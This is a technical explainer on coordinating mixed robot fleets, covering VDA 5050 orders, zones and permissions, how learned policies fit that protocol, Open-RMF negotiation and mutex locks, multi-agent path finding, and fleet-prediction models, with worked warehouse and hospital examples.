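VDA's own example has five nodes, called f, d, g, b and h. In the parts warehouse from the previous section, f could be the parts store and h the production line, with the forklift aisle between g and b. Fleet control releases only f, d and g. The delivery robot can then set off while a forklift is still using the aisle, and the robot will stop at g if the aisle stays busy.

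When the aisle is clear, fleet control sends an update that keeps the same order number and changes the update number from 0 to 1. The table shows both messages. The sequence numbers follow VDA's rule that nodes and edges share one count starting at zero.

| Part of the route | Sequence number | First message | Update 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node f | 0 | Released | Not sent again |
| Edge e1 | 1 | Released | Not sent again |
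| Node d | 2 | Released | Not sent again |
| Edge e3 | 3 | Released | Not sent again |
| Node g | 4 | Released, decision point | Sent again, unchanged |
| Edge e8 | 5 | Horizon | Released |
| Node b | 6 | Horizon | Released |
| Edge e9 | 7 | Horizon | Released |
| Node h | 8 | Horizon | Released, new decision point |
| Edge e10 | 9 | Absent | Horizon |
| Node i | 10 | Absent | Horizon |

Node g appears in both messages so that the robot can join the new stretch to the old one. The shared node also protects against lost messages. Suppose update 1 never arrives and fleet control sends update 2, which begins at h. The robot's base still ends at g, so the robot rejects the update and stops at g. Its state messages still show update number 0, so fleet control can determine what to resend. If the same update arrives twice, the robot ignores the second copy.

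Fleet control can change the horizon freely. If a pallet blocks the way beyond the aisle and fleet control has not yet released b, the update can replace b and h with a different route or leave them out.

Fleet control cannot change the base. Suppose it tried to take back the edge from d to g for a forklift. The message might arrive after the robot had passed d, or not at all, and fleet control would then send the forklift into an occupied stretch. VDA therefore tells fleet control to treat the base as if the robot had already driven it.

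### Driving on without a network

If a robot loses its connection to the broker, it keeps its order and completes the released part. Suppose fleet control has just released 30 metres to a robot that drives at 1.5 metres per second. If the network then fails, the robot may drive for another 20 seconds, and fleet control cannot stop or redirect it. The safety scanner still works, so the robot will stop for a person in its path.

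When the robot's regular signal stops, the broker publishes a "connection broken" message. Fleet control still has no data on how far the robot has driven, so it should keep the whole 30 metres clear until the robot reconnects or someone finds it.

Thirty metres is a long release. Van Duijkeren and colleagues describe a typical base as up to about 6 metres, which takes 4 seconds at 1.5 metres per second. A robot that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 2.25 metres to stop from that speed. With a 6-metre base, it must start braking after 2.5 seconds if no extension has arrived, compared with 18.5 seconds for a 30-metre base. The robot can set a flag in its state message when its base is running short, but that message can also get lost.

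A site with poor Wi-Fi might therefore prefer long releases, except near busy crossings. BlueBotics' fleet software goes further and sends vehicles all the data they need at the start, so that they depend less on Wi-Fi. Nicola Tomatis, the company's chief executive, describes this approach in the introduction published by IFR. He was comparing it with version 1.1 in 2021 and had a product to sell, but the advantage is real. The disadvantage, which the article does not discuss, is that it may be harder for fleet control to change a vehicle's route if the network fails after the vehicle sets off.

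### Cancelling an order

Fleet control can stop a robot within its base by sending the immediate command "cancelOrder". A freely navigating robot must stop as soon as possible, but a line-guided robot may continue to the next feasible node. If nodes are 10 metres apart and a line-guided robot has just passed one, it could drive for almost 7 more seconds at 1.5 metres per second.

The robot also cancels any actions it has not yet started and reports them as failed. It should stop a running action unless the action is listed in its factsheet as one that cannot be cancelled, in which case the robot finishes it. The robot reports the cancellation as complete and accepts a new order only after all movement and actions have ended. The new order can begin at a temporary node where the robot is standing, or at the last node it passed, with a tolerance wide enough to include its current position.

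Cancellation is therefore a slow way to change a route. VDA also calls it unreliable, because the command uses the same best-effort delivery as an order and a disconnected robot will not receive it. If fleet control only needs the robot to wait, "startPause" is usually better, because the robot keeps its order and can stop before the next node. Neither command replaces an emergency stop.

### From version 1.1 to version 3.0

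Sending a route piece by piece has been the basic idea since the first versions, but robots' freedom along the route is newer.

| Version | Published | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | August 2019 | First version |
| 1.1 | Mid-2020 | Revision of the first version |
| 2.0.0 | February 2022 | Factsheet, and new rules for accepting orders |
| 2.1.0 | August 2024 | Corridors for avoiding obstacles |
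| 3.0.0 | Spring 2026 | Zones and path sharing for freely navigating robots |

The standard had its first live test in Dortmund in 2021, when six vehicles from different makers drove together under another company's control software, according to Power Progress' *VDA 5050 2.0.0 for AGVs is launched*. By 2024, BMW was using it regularly. Andreas Steiner, a logistics manager there, told VDA that the company had already integrated several makers' robots and required the standard for new ones. BMW has also chaired the working group, so it is an unusually committed customer.

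Version 3.0 of VDA 5050 took three years, 32 workshops and more than 243 sets of proposed changes, according to *VDA 5050 3.0.0 Is Here* (Kuehn, 2026). Kuehn works for Idealworks, which took part, and credits the company with starting the work on zones and path sharing. The new version also removes ambiguities that had led suppliers to implement the standard differently.

Buyers probably won't face another incompatible version soon. A copy of VDA's notes for contributors lists version 4.0.0 as "currently not planned". The notes also rule out support for older versions, so a site that stays on version 2 will have to rely on its suppliers.

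### Corridors around a fixed path

A corridor lets a line-guided robot steer around an obstacle. Fleet control sets how far the robot may move to the left and to the right of an edge's path. The robot must return to the path afterward, and if it strays outside the corridor, it must stop and report an error.

The widths can apply to the robot's whole outline or only to its kinematic centre, a reference point on the robot. If a limit of 1 metre to the left applies to the centre, a robot 0.8 metres wide could have its side 1.4 metres from the path, which matters in a narrow aisle. VDA makes the centre the default and warns that fleet control has to allow for the extra space.

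Fleet control can also require the robot to request permission before it leaves the path. The robot makes a separate request for each edge, and only for edges in its base. If the permission expires or fleet control withdraws it, the robot either stops and waits for a person or goes back the way it came, as the order specifies.

### Ten kinds of zone

Zones let fleet control influence how a freely navigating robot gets from one node to the next. Each zone is a polygon on the map with one of ten types.

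| Purpose | Zone type | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control entry | BLOCKED | Stay out |
| Control entry | RELEASE | Enter only with permission |
| Control behaviour inside | LINE_GUIDED | Follow the fixed path |
| Control behaviour inside | COORDINATED_REPLANNING | Change path only with permission |
| Control behaviour inside | SPEED_LIMIT | Drive no faster than the limit, from the moment of entry |
| Control behaviour inside | ACTION | Perform set actions on entering, crossing or leaving |
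| Influence the route | PRIORITY | Prefer this area when planning |
| Influence the route | PENALTY | Avoid this area when planning |
| Set a direction | DIRECTED | Drive one way |
| Set a direction | BIDIRECTED | Drive one way or its exact opposite |

For the first six types, a robot counts as inside the zone as soon as any part of its outline or load crosses the border. For the other four, it counts as inside only when its kinematic centre crosses. The two direction types have softer and stricter settings. In the middle setting of a DIRECTED zone, for example, a robot may swerve around an obstacle but must never drive against the direction of traffic.

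Only fleet control may change the zones. It sends them as a numbered set for one map, and any change requires a new numbered set, so two robots with the same set number should be following the same rules. VDA specifies what happens in most cases where zones overlap. A BLOCKED zone overrides every other type, and the lowest of several speed limits applies.

A zone can also override a released route. If fleet control releases a node that lies inside a BLOCKED zone, the robot must not drive to it. If the node lies in a RELEASE zone, the robot still has to request access. In the warehouse, a RELEASE zone where the delivery robots cross the forklift aisle would therefore add a second check after the order.

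### Requesting permission

A robot requests access to a RELEASE zone in four steps:

1. It adds a request with a unique number to its state message and marks it "REQUESTED".
2. Fleet control grants the request, rejects it or puts it in a queue. A grant can include an expiry time, which fleet control can later extend.
3. The robot marks the request "GRANTED", enters the zone and keeps the request in its state message while it is inside.
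4. The robot removes the request after it has left, which frees the zone for others.

In a COORDINATED_REPLANNING zone, the robot also has to send the path it plans to take. It can propose several paths at once and choose among those that fleet control approves.

Two rules deal with lost messages. If the robot gets no answer, it has no permission and must wait outside the zone. If fleet control revokes a permission, it must treat the permission as still granted until the robot confirms the change. A lost message can therefore make a robot wait unnecessarily or leave a zone empty for too long, but it should not let two robots into the same zone.

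If a robot loses permission inside a RELEASE zone, the zone's settings determine whether it stops, continues on its way or carries out an evacuation routine. By default, it stops and reports an error. Stopping is cautious in an open hall, but at a crossing it leaves the robot where others need to pass, so the site should probably choose one of the other two options there.

Version 3.0 gives conflicting instructions for how a robot should confirm a revocation. The chapter on zones instructs the robot to remove the request from its state message. The chapter on requests instructs a robot that is already inside to mark the request "REVOKED" and keep it there until it has finished stopping or leaving. The first instruction is risky because a robot also removes its request to report that it has left. If the robot's supplier followed the chapter on zones and the fleet-control supplier followed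 the chapter on requests, fleet control could treat an occupied zone as free. Fleet control would catch the error if it compared the request with the robot's reported position. An operator can test for the problem by revoking a permission while a robot is inside the zone.

Expiry times also limit what a disconnected robot can do. In the earlier example, the robot had 30 metres of released route and could drive for 20 seconds. Suppose a RELEASE zone begins 12 metres along that route, which the robot would reach after 8 seconds. If its permission expires after 5 seconds, it has to stop at the border. This works only if the robot's clock agrees with fleet control's. If the robot's clock is 4 seconds slow, it will treat the permission as valid for 9 seconds and drive in.

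### Permission based on old information

Permission messages cannot correct outdated information in fleet control. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a simulation in which the central software sent two vehicles to the same transfer point. The software's last update listed the point as ready, but the machinery there was still moving and had no way to report this. The second vehicle committed to the transfer after 12 seconds, and neither vehicle could finish.

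Markaj and colleagues then added a program that gives a vehicle's sensors precedence when the vehicle nears the transfer point. After 7 seconds, the first vehicle's sensors corrected the central record, the software held the second vehicle back, and both transfers succeeded. The result was the same when they sent the messages in VDA 5050 format and used the ordinary pause command to hold the second vehicle.

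This is one simulated case with thresholds that the researchers set by hand, so it doesn't establish how often such deadlocks happen or how well the method would work in a busy building. But it shows that a site could solve this kind of problem without new messages if somebody writes the logic for deciding which information to trust.

### Sharing planned paths

A freely navigating robot must share two versions of its plan. The longer one, the planned path, is a smooth curve that starts at the robot's current position and covers at least the whole base, but it contains no times. The shorter one, the intermediate path, is a series of straight segments through the area the robot's sensors can currently detect, with an estimated time of arrival for each point.

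Fleet control can use these paths to see where two robots will cross, but it gets arrival times only for the near part. If the delivery robot's sensors detect 10 metres of clear aisle, its intermediate path might cover about 7 seconds of driving. For a crossing 25 metres away, fleet control has to estimate the arrival time from the curve and the robot's speed.

The times can also be out of date, because a robot only has to send a state message every 30 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, it could travel 45 metres between messages. Passing a node triggers a message sooner, but VDA does not list a changed path as a trigger. A site that relies on shared paths should therefore set a shorter interval or use the optional "visualization" topic, which carries the same paths at a rate the integrator chooses.

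The robot may change its path after sharing it, except in COORDINATED_REPLANNING and LINE_GUIDED zones. A robot with a scripted planner will usually follow the path it shared unless something gets in the way.

### If a learned policy drives

A VLA that drives the robot cannot supply the planned path by itself, because the path must cover at least the base and the action chunks described in the first section last only 1 to 2.5 seconds. Even a typical 6-metre base takes 4 seconds to drive at 1.5 metres per second. A 30-metre base takes 20 seconds, so the VLA would have computed at most an eighth of the path the robot has to share.

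Fleet control could shorten the base to match the chunk, but the robot would then have to drive more slowly, which might be acceptable on a ward but would be expensive in a factory. A 1.6-second chunk covers 2.4 metres at 1.5 metres per second, and the robot needs 2.25 metres of that to brake at the rate used earlier. To keep the robot at full speed, fleet control would have to extend the base about every tenth of a second, which is impractical over a network that may lose messages.

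The maker could instead add a conventional planner that generates a path for fleet control while the VLA drives the robot. The messages would be valid, but the path would be accurate only if the VLA followed it. VDA 5050 has no field for how closely a robot usually keeps to its shared path, so fleet control could not distinguish this robot from one whose planner controls the wheels. An operator could measure how far the robot strays by comparing its shared paths with its recorded positions over a few weeks.

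COORDINATED_REPLANNING zones would be harder still. A VLA that computes a new chunk every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds makes 20 to 33 plans during a 10-second crossing. If each counted as a change of path, the robot would need permission for each one. A corridor suits a learned policy better, because the robot may move freely between two boundaries. Separate software can check the robot's position against those boundaries and stop it if necessary, whatever the VLA computes.

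A learned policy could also break the rule for lost connections. If the model runs in the cloud, the failure that cuts the robot off from the broker may also cut it off from the model, and the robot would then stop partway along its base instead of completing it. It is unlikely to meet another robot there, because fleet control should already be keeping that stretch clear, but it could block the aisle for other traffic.

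An agent layer above a scripted navigator causes none of these problems with paths, but a robot under VDA 5050 has no message for requesting a different destination. It can request access to a zone, a new path inside one, or the use of a corridor. If the agent layer determines that the robot should fetch a missing box before going to the production line, it could report this in the free-text information field. VDA forbids fleet control from using that field for decisions, so a person or other software would have to create the new order.

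### If it only moves the arm

Most of these problems disappear if the robot keeps a conventional planner for driving and uses learning only to handle objects. Many robots can work this way, and makers have good reason to choose it, since learned control helps more with handling varied items than with driving along a corridor. The robot could drive to the shelf under its planner, stop, and switch to the learned policy. This works well for wheeled robots but less well for humanoids whose models control the whole body, since the same network may control both walking and reaching.

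With this division, the robot can share its path and request permissions as usual, but fleet control gets no forecast of its actions, such as where the arm will go during a "pick" or when the pick will finish.

Zones do little to fill this gap, because they constrain where the robot is, not what its arms do. A zone has no height, so it cannot allow an arm to reach over a table but not across the floor beside it. A speed limit applies to driving, which VDA defines separately from the movement of load-handling devices, so a robot parked in a 0.3-metre-per-second zone could swing its arm at full speed without breaking the limit. An outline-based zone might cover an arm that reaches across its border if the maker counts the arm as part of the outline, but VDA's zone rules do not mention arms.

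Suppose a delivery robot 0.7 metres wide parks against the shelves in a 2.5-metre aisle. That leaves 1.8 metres, so a forklift 1.2 metres wide can pass with 0.6 metres to spare. If an arm mounted in the middle of the robot can reach 0.8 metres in any direction, it can extend 0.45 metres past the robot's side into the aisle. The forklift then has only 0.15 metres to spare, and nothing in the fleet's messages shows the change. The safety functions on both machines might prevent a collision, depending on the height their scanners cover, but the forklift would still have to stop.

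A site can reduce this risk with the existing messages. The maker could add an outline of the arm at full reach to the factsheet, and fleet control could keep that area clear during every "pick". The site could also put an ACTION zone around the aisle to make the robot fold its arm on entry, if the maker provides such an action. Declaring the pick as "HARD", as in the earlier example, prevents automatic driving and other actions while the arm works. These measures would also help with scripted arms, but an engineer can often calculate the space a scripted arm will need for a particular pick. With a learned policy, the safe assumption is that the arm may use its full reach, unless separate software limits its joints.

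The effects of a cancelled order or a lost connection are also harder to predict when a learned policy controls the arm. If fleet control cancels an order while the arm is pulling a bag from a shelf, the robot should stop the action and report it as failed. The bag may then be in the tray, in the gripper or hanging over the edge of the shelf. A scripted arm can have a written routine for each stage of the movement, but a learned policy has one only if its developers trained or added it. A robot may also begin a pick while disconnected, because the released part of an order includes the actions at its nodes. The site can make this less likely by leaving the shelf node in the horizon until the robot is close and its connection is working, but the connection could still fail after the release.

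## Sharing corridors and preventing deadlock

VDA 5050's orders and zones let fleet control hold a robot back, but whoever builds the traffic system has to decide how to choose which robot goes first. The fleets can negotiate, a lock can admit one robot at a time, or a central program can plan every path together. Open-RMF began with negotiation, added locks because negotiation kept failing in tight spaces, and is now moving to central planning.

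### The traffic schedule

Each fleet adapter in Open-RMF posts its robots' intended routes, with times, to a shared traffic schedule. The Open Source Robotics Foundation's *RMF Core Overview* describes the schedule as a live database that changes whenever a robot is late, cancels a job or takes another route. Before sending a robot out, a fleet's planner can read the schedule and pick a route that stays clear of all the others.

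The software also searches the schedule for future conflicts. OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines two circles around each robot. The footprint is roughly the robot's physical size, and the vicinity is the space other vehicles should stay out of. A conflict occurs when one robot's footprint would enter another's vicinity. If the footprint has a radius of 0.4 metres and the vicinity 0.7 metres, two robots conflict whenever their centres come within 1.1 metres of each other. In a corridor 1.8 metres wide, they could just fit past each other, but the software would still detect a conflict.

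Two robots driving the same way along a lane do not conflict in this sense. The second robot only has to stay out of each stretch until the first has left it. An Open-RMF maintainer who posts as mxgrey calls this a "traffic dependency" in *Suboptimal lane sharing between multiple robots* (2022). Open-RMF sends the second robot only along the part of its path known to be clear, much as fleet control does with the base in VDA 5050.

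### Two robots in a narrow corridor

Suppose the linen robot and the medicine robot from the first section both need a corridor 20 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. They drive at 1 metre per second, so each takes 20 seconds to cross. The linen robot plans to enter from the west at 10:00:00, and the medicine robot from the east five seconds later. They would meet 12.5 metres from the western end.

Open-RMF then goes through these steps:

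1. The schedule software sends a conflict notice to both fleet adapters.
2. Each adapter proposes the route it would prefer.
3. Each adapter answers the other's proposal with a route that its own robot can carry out. If the linen robot goes first, the medicine robot waits until 10:00:20 and loses 15 seconds. If the medicine robot goes first, the linen robot waits until 10:00:25 and loses 25 seconds.
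4. A separate program, called the judge, gives each pair of routes a penalty and chooses the pair with the lowest.
5. The adapters pass the chosen routes to their robots.

OSRF's default judge treats all vehicles as equal and minimises the total delay, so the medicine robot waits. A hospital could install a judge with different priorities. If a second of delay counted double for medicines, the penalty would be 30 for delaying the medicine robot and 25 for delaying the linen robot, so the linen robot would wait instead. A fleet with an urgent job can also post a conflicting route to force a negotiation.

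The medicine robot has to wait to one side of the eastern entrance. If it waits in the doorway, the linen robot will cross the whole corridor and then have no way out.

Neither adapter needs to know what the other maker's robots can do, because each proposes only routes that suit its own robots. This lets makers keep their planning software private, but the number of proposals grows quickly with the number of fleets. *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare* (2020), a set of slides from Changi General Hospital, works through a conflict among three fleets. The fleets make 15 proposals, which form six complete plans with penalties from 3.26 to 10.1. Five fleets working through every combination in the same way would need 325 proposals to form 120 plans.

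### How much control each maker allows

Negotiation works best if every robot can change its route, but some makers do not let other software reroute their robots. OSRF therefore distinguishes four levels of control.

| Level | What the fleet sends | What Open-RMF can send back | What the robot can do at the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Location | A conflict-free route, or a request to stop or dock | Wait, take another way or back out |
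| Traffic light | Location and intended path | When to move and when to pause | Wait, but keep to its own path |
| Read-only | Location and intended path | Nothing | Carry on as announced |
| No interface | Nothing | Nothing | Carry on unannounced |

If the linen robot is read-only, only the medicine robot can adjust. It can wait outside, use another corridor, or get through before the linen robot arrives. If the linen robot's route appears on the schedule when the medicine robot is already halfway along, the medicine robot may have to reverse. OSRF allows at most one read-only fleet in any shared space because robots from two such fleets could meet head-on, and Open-RMF couldn't move either one.

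This limit affects sites that rely on the MassRobotics standard. *Traffic Management Interfaces for the Next Generation*, a design proposal from Open-RMF's developers, would treat robots that send only MassRobotics messages as read-only. A site with two such fleets in the same corridors would exceed the limit. The developers would also use a read-only connection where a customer adds Open-RMF to a working VDA 5050 site without changing the existing setup, and they warn that some deadlocks may then be unavoidable.

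Traffic-light control depends on pause commands arriving at the right time. If the command to pause takes half a second to arrive, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels half a metre too far, which may put it in a junction. If the command arrives too early, the robot may stop in the way of another one. The developers solve this by sending the robot a point on its path that it must not pass, so that its own navigation software can stop it in time.

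A robot driven by a VLA could probably work at the traffic-light level, since ordinary software can pause it. But it would still have to announce a path for the other robots to plan around. If it then took a different path, sharing a corridor with it would be harder than sharing one with a read-only robot that kept to its announced path.

### When negotiation fails

When a negotiation ends without a plan, the robots keep driving towards their goals, and Open-RMF tries again a few seconds later if the conflict remains. In *Scalability of OpenRMF for large multi-robot deployments in dynamic environments (e.g., airports)*, a maintainer writes that conflicts generally resolve quickly in wide open spaces, where robots can steer around each other. In narrow spaces, the lane map needs careful design to help the software find a solution.

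Some users consider this dangerous. In *Robots Continue Moving with Conflict Plan After Negotiation Forfeit, Creating Safety Concerns*, alex-roba argued that all the robots in a conflict should stop until the negotiation succeeds. In February 2025, mxgrey replied that the developers had deliberately kept the robots moving, for four reasons. Makers did not want Open-RMF to control their robots strictly, and had generally assured the developers that the robots could avoid collisions. The developers also expected robots to settle some conflicts by themselves, and stopping one robot could delay many others.

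The developers no longer stand by those assumptions. In real deployments, they found that many robots had blind spots or reacted late to moving obstacles, and that emergency stops sometimes left too little margin to prevent a dangerous collision. Robots could resolve conflicts themselves only when they had plenty of room. Negotiation was hardest once two robots were face to face, so letting them approach each other caused more delay than it prevented. mxgrey, a maintainer, gives no failure counts but has little reason to exaggerate the faults of the project's own design.

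Users have reported several situations that the negotiation handles badly:

- **Swapping places.** In *How to avoid robots collision and deadlock?*, each of two robots wants the spot where the other is standing. Open-RMF plans only up to the moment when a robot reaches its goal, so it may miss the fact that the robot will block others there.
- **Sharing a destination.** No valid plan lets two robots end up in the same place, as mxgrey points out in *RMF Traffic occasionally fails to manage multiple robots* (2022). The developers later added a reservation system, which gives one robot the spot and sends the other to a parking space. ROSCon's *The State of Open-RMF* (2024), a talk at the main conference for users of the Robot Operating System, describes it.
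- **Two-way lanes.** In *High CPU Utilization During Negotiation Phase in Open-RMF*, a user gave ten delivery tasks to simulated robots on two-way lanes, and all the robots eventually stopped. The advice was to make the lanes one-way. The user needed traffic in both directions, which would probably require a more advanced planner.

Parallel one-way lanes, like the two sides of a street, make negotiation much more reliable because robots no longer have to swap places. But a user in *Deconflict issue* objected that two MiR100 robots, a common delivery model, often have no room to pass each other.

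### Letting one robot in at a time

Open-RMF's developers added mutex (short for "mutual exclusion") groups for such places. An installer marks a set of lanes and stopping points as one group, and a robot must lock the group before it enters. *New release of Open-RMF on iron and rolling*, which introduced the feature, specifies that only one robot can hold the lock at a time. Other robots wait outside, even if the negotiation would have let them in.

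In the corridor example, the installer would put the 20-metre stretch in a mutex group and provide a waiting place beyond each end. Whichever robot gets the lock goes first. ROSCon's *Scaling Open RMF from a Test Bench → Lab → Controlled Environment → Production* describes an installation with long, narrow hallways and heavy foot traffic, where the team used mutex groups to reduce deadlocks.

The lock also keeps out robots that could safely follow each other. Two robots travelling the same way, five seconds apart, could both cross the corridor in 25 seconds, but with a mutex group they need at least 40. mxgrey therefore recommends using mutex groups only in hazardous areas and negotiation everywhere else.

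A lock can also be released while a robot is still inside the corridor. In *Mutex group is released when robot is not performing task*, cwrx777 noticed that Open-RMF released a lock about ten seconds after the robot finished its task, even though the robot had not moved. mxgrey answered that Open-RMF cannot reasonably manage traffic around fully idle robots, and recommended the "responsive wait" setting for any robot that must idle in a busy area. An operator can test for this before opening day by letting a robot finish a job inside a locked corridor, waiting half a minute, and sending a second robot there.

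Another option is to make the robots more predictable. *Vicinity and Footprint* advises tuning freely navigating robots to keep a straight line in narrow passages and stop for obstacles instead of swerving. A corridor that would otherwise need a lock may then fit two one-way lanes, though the junctions at each end still need mutex groups. For a scripted robot, this can require changing only a few settings. A learned policy may have no such settings, so its maker might have to retrain it or switch to a scripted controller for the passage.

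### Planning every path together

A central planner can avoid many of these failures because it considers all the robots' routes at once. Researchers call the problem of planning these routes together multi-agent path finding (MAPF). *Advancing MAPF Toward the Real World* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, which divides the floor into locations and time into steps. At each step, a robot either moves to a neighbouring location or stays where it is.

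If *pᵢ*(*t*) is the location of robot *i* at step *t*, a plan must satisfy two rules for every pair of robots *i* and *j*:

- They are never in the same place, so *pᵢ*(*t*) ≠ *pⱼ*(*t*).
- They never swap places, so *pᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *pⱼ*(*t*) and *pⱼ*(*t* + 1) = *pᵢ*(*t*) cannot both be true.

The planner usually looks for the plan with the shortest total travel time among those that satisfy both rules. The second rule stops the linen and medicine robots from driving through each other in the corridor.

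Planners search for such a plan in different ways. Prioritised planning, which van Duijkeren and colleagues describe as still common in industry, plans one robot at a time and treats the earlier robots as moving obstacles. It is fast, but an early robot's route can leave a later one with no route. Conflict-based search first plans each robot's best route alone. When two routes collide, it tries two alternatives, each barring one of the robots from that place at that time, and continues until no collisions remain. ROSCon compares Open-RMF's negotiation to this method, but a central planner can explore the alternatives itself, while Open-RMF has to ask each fleet for another proposal.

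In a mixed fleet, getting the makers to let one program choose their robots' paths is now harder than computing those paths quickly. Yan and colleagues write that the best planners can handle hundreds of robots within seconds. Lin, Chen and colleagues write in *Flexibility-Based Traffic Flow Optimisation in Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* that recent methods can coordinate thousands in real time while new tasks keep arriving.

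### Carrying out the plan when robots are late

Robots in real factories often run late, but the standard planning problem assumes that every robot moves exactly on time. In October 2022, van Duijkeren and colleagues described a typical plant of 50 to 200 robots in which tasks usually ran up to 5 minutes late. In 5 minutes, 15 robots could have crossed the 20-second corridor one after another. Van Duijkeren and colleagues also point out that people may park forklifts and tugger trains in the driving lanes for long periods, which no planner can foresee.

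One solution is to make all robots wait after each step until the slowest has finished, but this wastes a lot of time. Another is to compute a new plan after every delay, which takes a lot of computation in a large fleet. Yan and colleagues instead keep the plan's order of actions but discard its exact times. Their software uses an Action Dependency Graph, a network of the robots' actions with two kinds of link. One kind makes each robot carry out its own actions in sequence. The other makes a robot wait until another robot has finished with a shared place.

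In the corridor, the second kind of link would connect "linen robot leaves the corridor" to "medicine robot enters the corridor". If someone stops the linen robot to talk to it and it takes 35 seconds instead of 20, the medicine robot waits 15 seconds longer. The robots don't collide, and no one has to compute a new plan.

But a fixed order can waste time. If a bed blocks the linen robot for three minutes before it reaches the corridor, the medicine robot has to wait beside an empty passage. Van Duijkeren and colleagues describe a later method, the Switchable Action Dependency Graph, which can change the order after a delay and still guarantee that the robots won't deadlock.

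Yan and colleagues tested how plans execute in SMART, a physics simulator that includes communication delays and imperfect movement. It handled up to 2,000 robots. Every plan in their tests ran to completion without deadlock, but robots could take much longer in larger fleets. On a warehouse map, the average robot took 123 seconds to finish its route in a fleet of 10 and 612 seconds in a fleet of 1,000.

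They also ran a plan ten times on seven small real robots, on a grid of 4 by 6 cells, each 30 centimetres wide. All ten runs succeeded. The average travel time was 48.5 seconds, close to the 45.7 seconds in simulation, but the standard deviation was 8.8 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds in simulation. The robots had simple scripted controllers, a motion-capture system tracked their positions, and no people were in the way. The order held despite so much variation, which is encouraging, but a simulation this consistent is a poor guide to how punctual a real fleet will be.

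### Open-RMF's new order of work

Open-RMF's developers published a roadmap for a new generation of the software on 6 April 2026. The *Next Generation Open-RMF Roadmap* lists six stages:

1. Central traffic planning for mixed fleets, including new plans when something goes wrong
2. Doors, lifts and queues for shared resources
3. The existing task system, rebuilt on the new software
4. Compatibility with existing fleet adapters
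5. A more flexible task system
6. Negotiation between separate traffic systems

Negotiation was central to the original design but now comes last. The order makes sense given the failures described above, but it affects sites differently. A new site whose robot makers all accept outside routes could start after stage 1, if it has its own task software and needs no lifts or doors. A site that already uses Open-RMF should wait for stage 4 if it wants the easiest transition. A site where two makers insist on keeping their own traffic managers needs to wait for stage 6. The developers give target dates but do not commit to them.

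Progress since April has been partial. *Interop SIG, 06 August 2026* (2026) announced a demonstration of two additions to the prototype. One prevents two robots from being assigned the same destination, and parks or queues the robots that have to wait. The other combines the robots' recent observations into a shared map of obstacles, so that the planner can find a new route when something blocks the current one. *res mapf*, software from the ROS-Industrial project, already uses the prototype's messages with a multi-agent planner. In October, users of the Open Robotics forum were still discussing traffic planning for dense, narrow industrial sites.

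The new design also includes "safe zones" for freely navigating robots. The software divides the floor among the robots, and each may choose its own path within its share, which changes as other robots pass. Like VDA 5050's corridors, these zones may suit learned policies fairly well, because the robot only has to stay inside a boundary.

The developers have also proposed a delay message, in which a robot would report where it is stuck and estimate when it will move again. If the robot cannot give an estimate, it can mark the delay as indefinite, and the planner then allows for the possibility that the space may never become free. A robot with a learned picking skill could use this message when a pick takes longer than expected. But if it marked every difficult pick as indefinite, other robots would make many unnecessary detours.

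### Learning to predict a whole fleet

The traffic system itself can also use learned models. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes models that predict how an entire warehouse fleet will move. Amazon trained them on records of the positions, goals and movements of its hundreds of thousands of mobile robots. The company hopes to use such models to forecast congestion, choose routes and reschedule jobs before queues form.

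The researchers compared four designs. The robot-centric model predicts each robot's next action, such as moving forward, turning or waiting, from the recent history of that robot and its surroundings. Simple rules then compute where the action leaves the robot, and the model predicts again from there. The other three designs use information about more of the floor at once, as the table shows.

| Design | What the model receives | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Average position error | Error in congestion delay |
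|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | The 30 nearest robots, with nearby markers and objects | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot's recent history and a snapshot of the whole floor | 840 million | 700,000 | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The whole floor as a picture, with one pixel per robot | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | A network of robots and locations | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

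The test used seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that the models had not seen in training. Each model predicted the next 60 seconds, and the researchers compared its predictions with what the robots did. The position error is the average distance between the predicted and real paths, after adjusting for differences in timing.

Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose because of other robots. If a trip takes 100 seconds in traffic and would take 80 on an empty floor, the congestion delay is 20%. With its 3.4% error, the robot-centric model would predict a delay of between about 19.3% and 20.7%. The image-floor model has a much larger error and could predict 57%. Its predicted robot positions also jumped across the floor from one second to the next.

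The robot-centric model did best on most measures, but the robot-floor model better predicted when robots would load and unload. The graph-floor model came fairly close to the robot-centric model in predicting position, with about a seventh of its parameters. Both seem to benefit from concentrating on local interactions, but the models differed so much in size and training data that the comparison is rough. In further tests, larger versions of these two designs improved with additional data.

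An average error of almost 9 metres is too large for deciding which robot should enter a doorway next. The forecast of total congestion is much more useful because it could help a planner avoid a busy aisle. *DeepFleet* cites several earlier projects that used learned predictions to guide a conventional search and found better solutions faster. This seems safer, since the planner still enforces the rules against collisions even if a wrong forecast produces a slow route.

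It is hard to know how well this would transfer to a hospital or a mixed factory. Amazon's robots are similar in size and movement and get their tasks from one central system. Few sites have millions of robot-hours of records, and a mixed fleet's records would be in several makers' formats.

### The cost of unpredictable arrivals

A shared corridor can handle fewer crossings when robots are less punctual. In an illustrative example, a corridor takes 20 seconds to cross and admits one robot at a time. Fleet control books crossings in advance, and each robot's arrival time varies around its booking with a standard deviation of *σ* seconds. If two arrival times vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √2 × *σ*. To be 99% sure that the second robot arrives after the first has left, fleet control must add a margin of 2.33 × √2 × *σ*,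 or about 3.3*σ*, to the 20 seconds between bookings. The corridor can then handle 3,600 / (20 + 3.3*σ*) crossings per hour.

| Standard deviation of arrival | Margin between robots | Crossings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 s | 180 |
| 1 s | 3.3 s | 155 |
| 5 s | 16.4 s | 99 |
| 10 s | 32.9 s | 68 |

When the standard deviation grows from 1 to 5 seconds, the corridor loses more than a third of its capacity, although every robot still crosses in 20 seconds. Even with the margin, about one robot an hour would arrive too early and have to wait.

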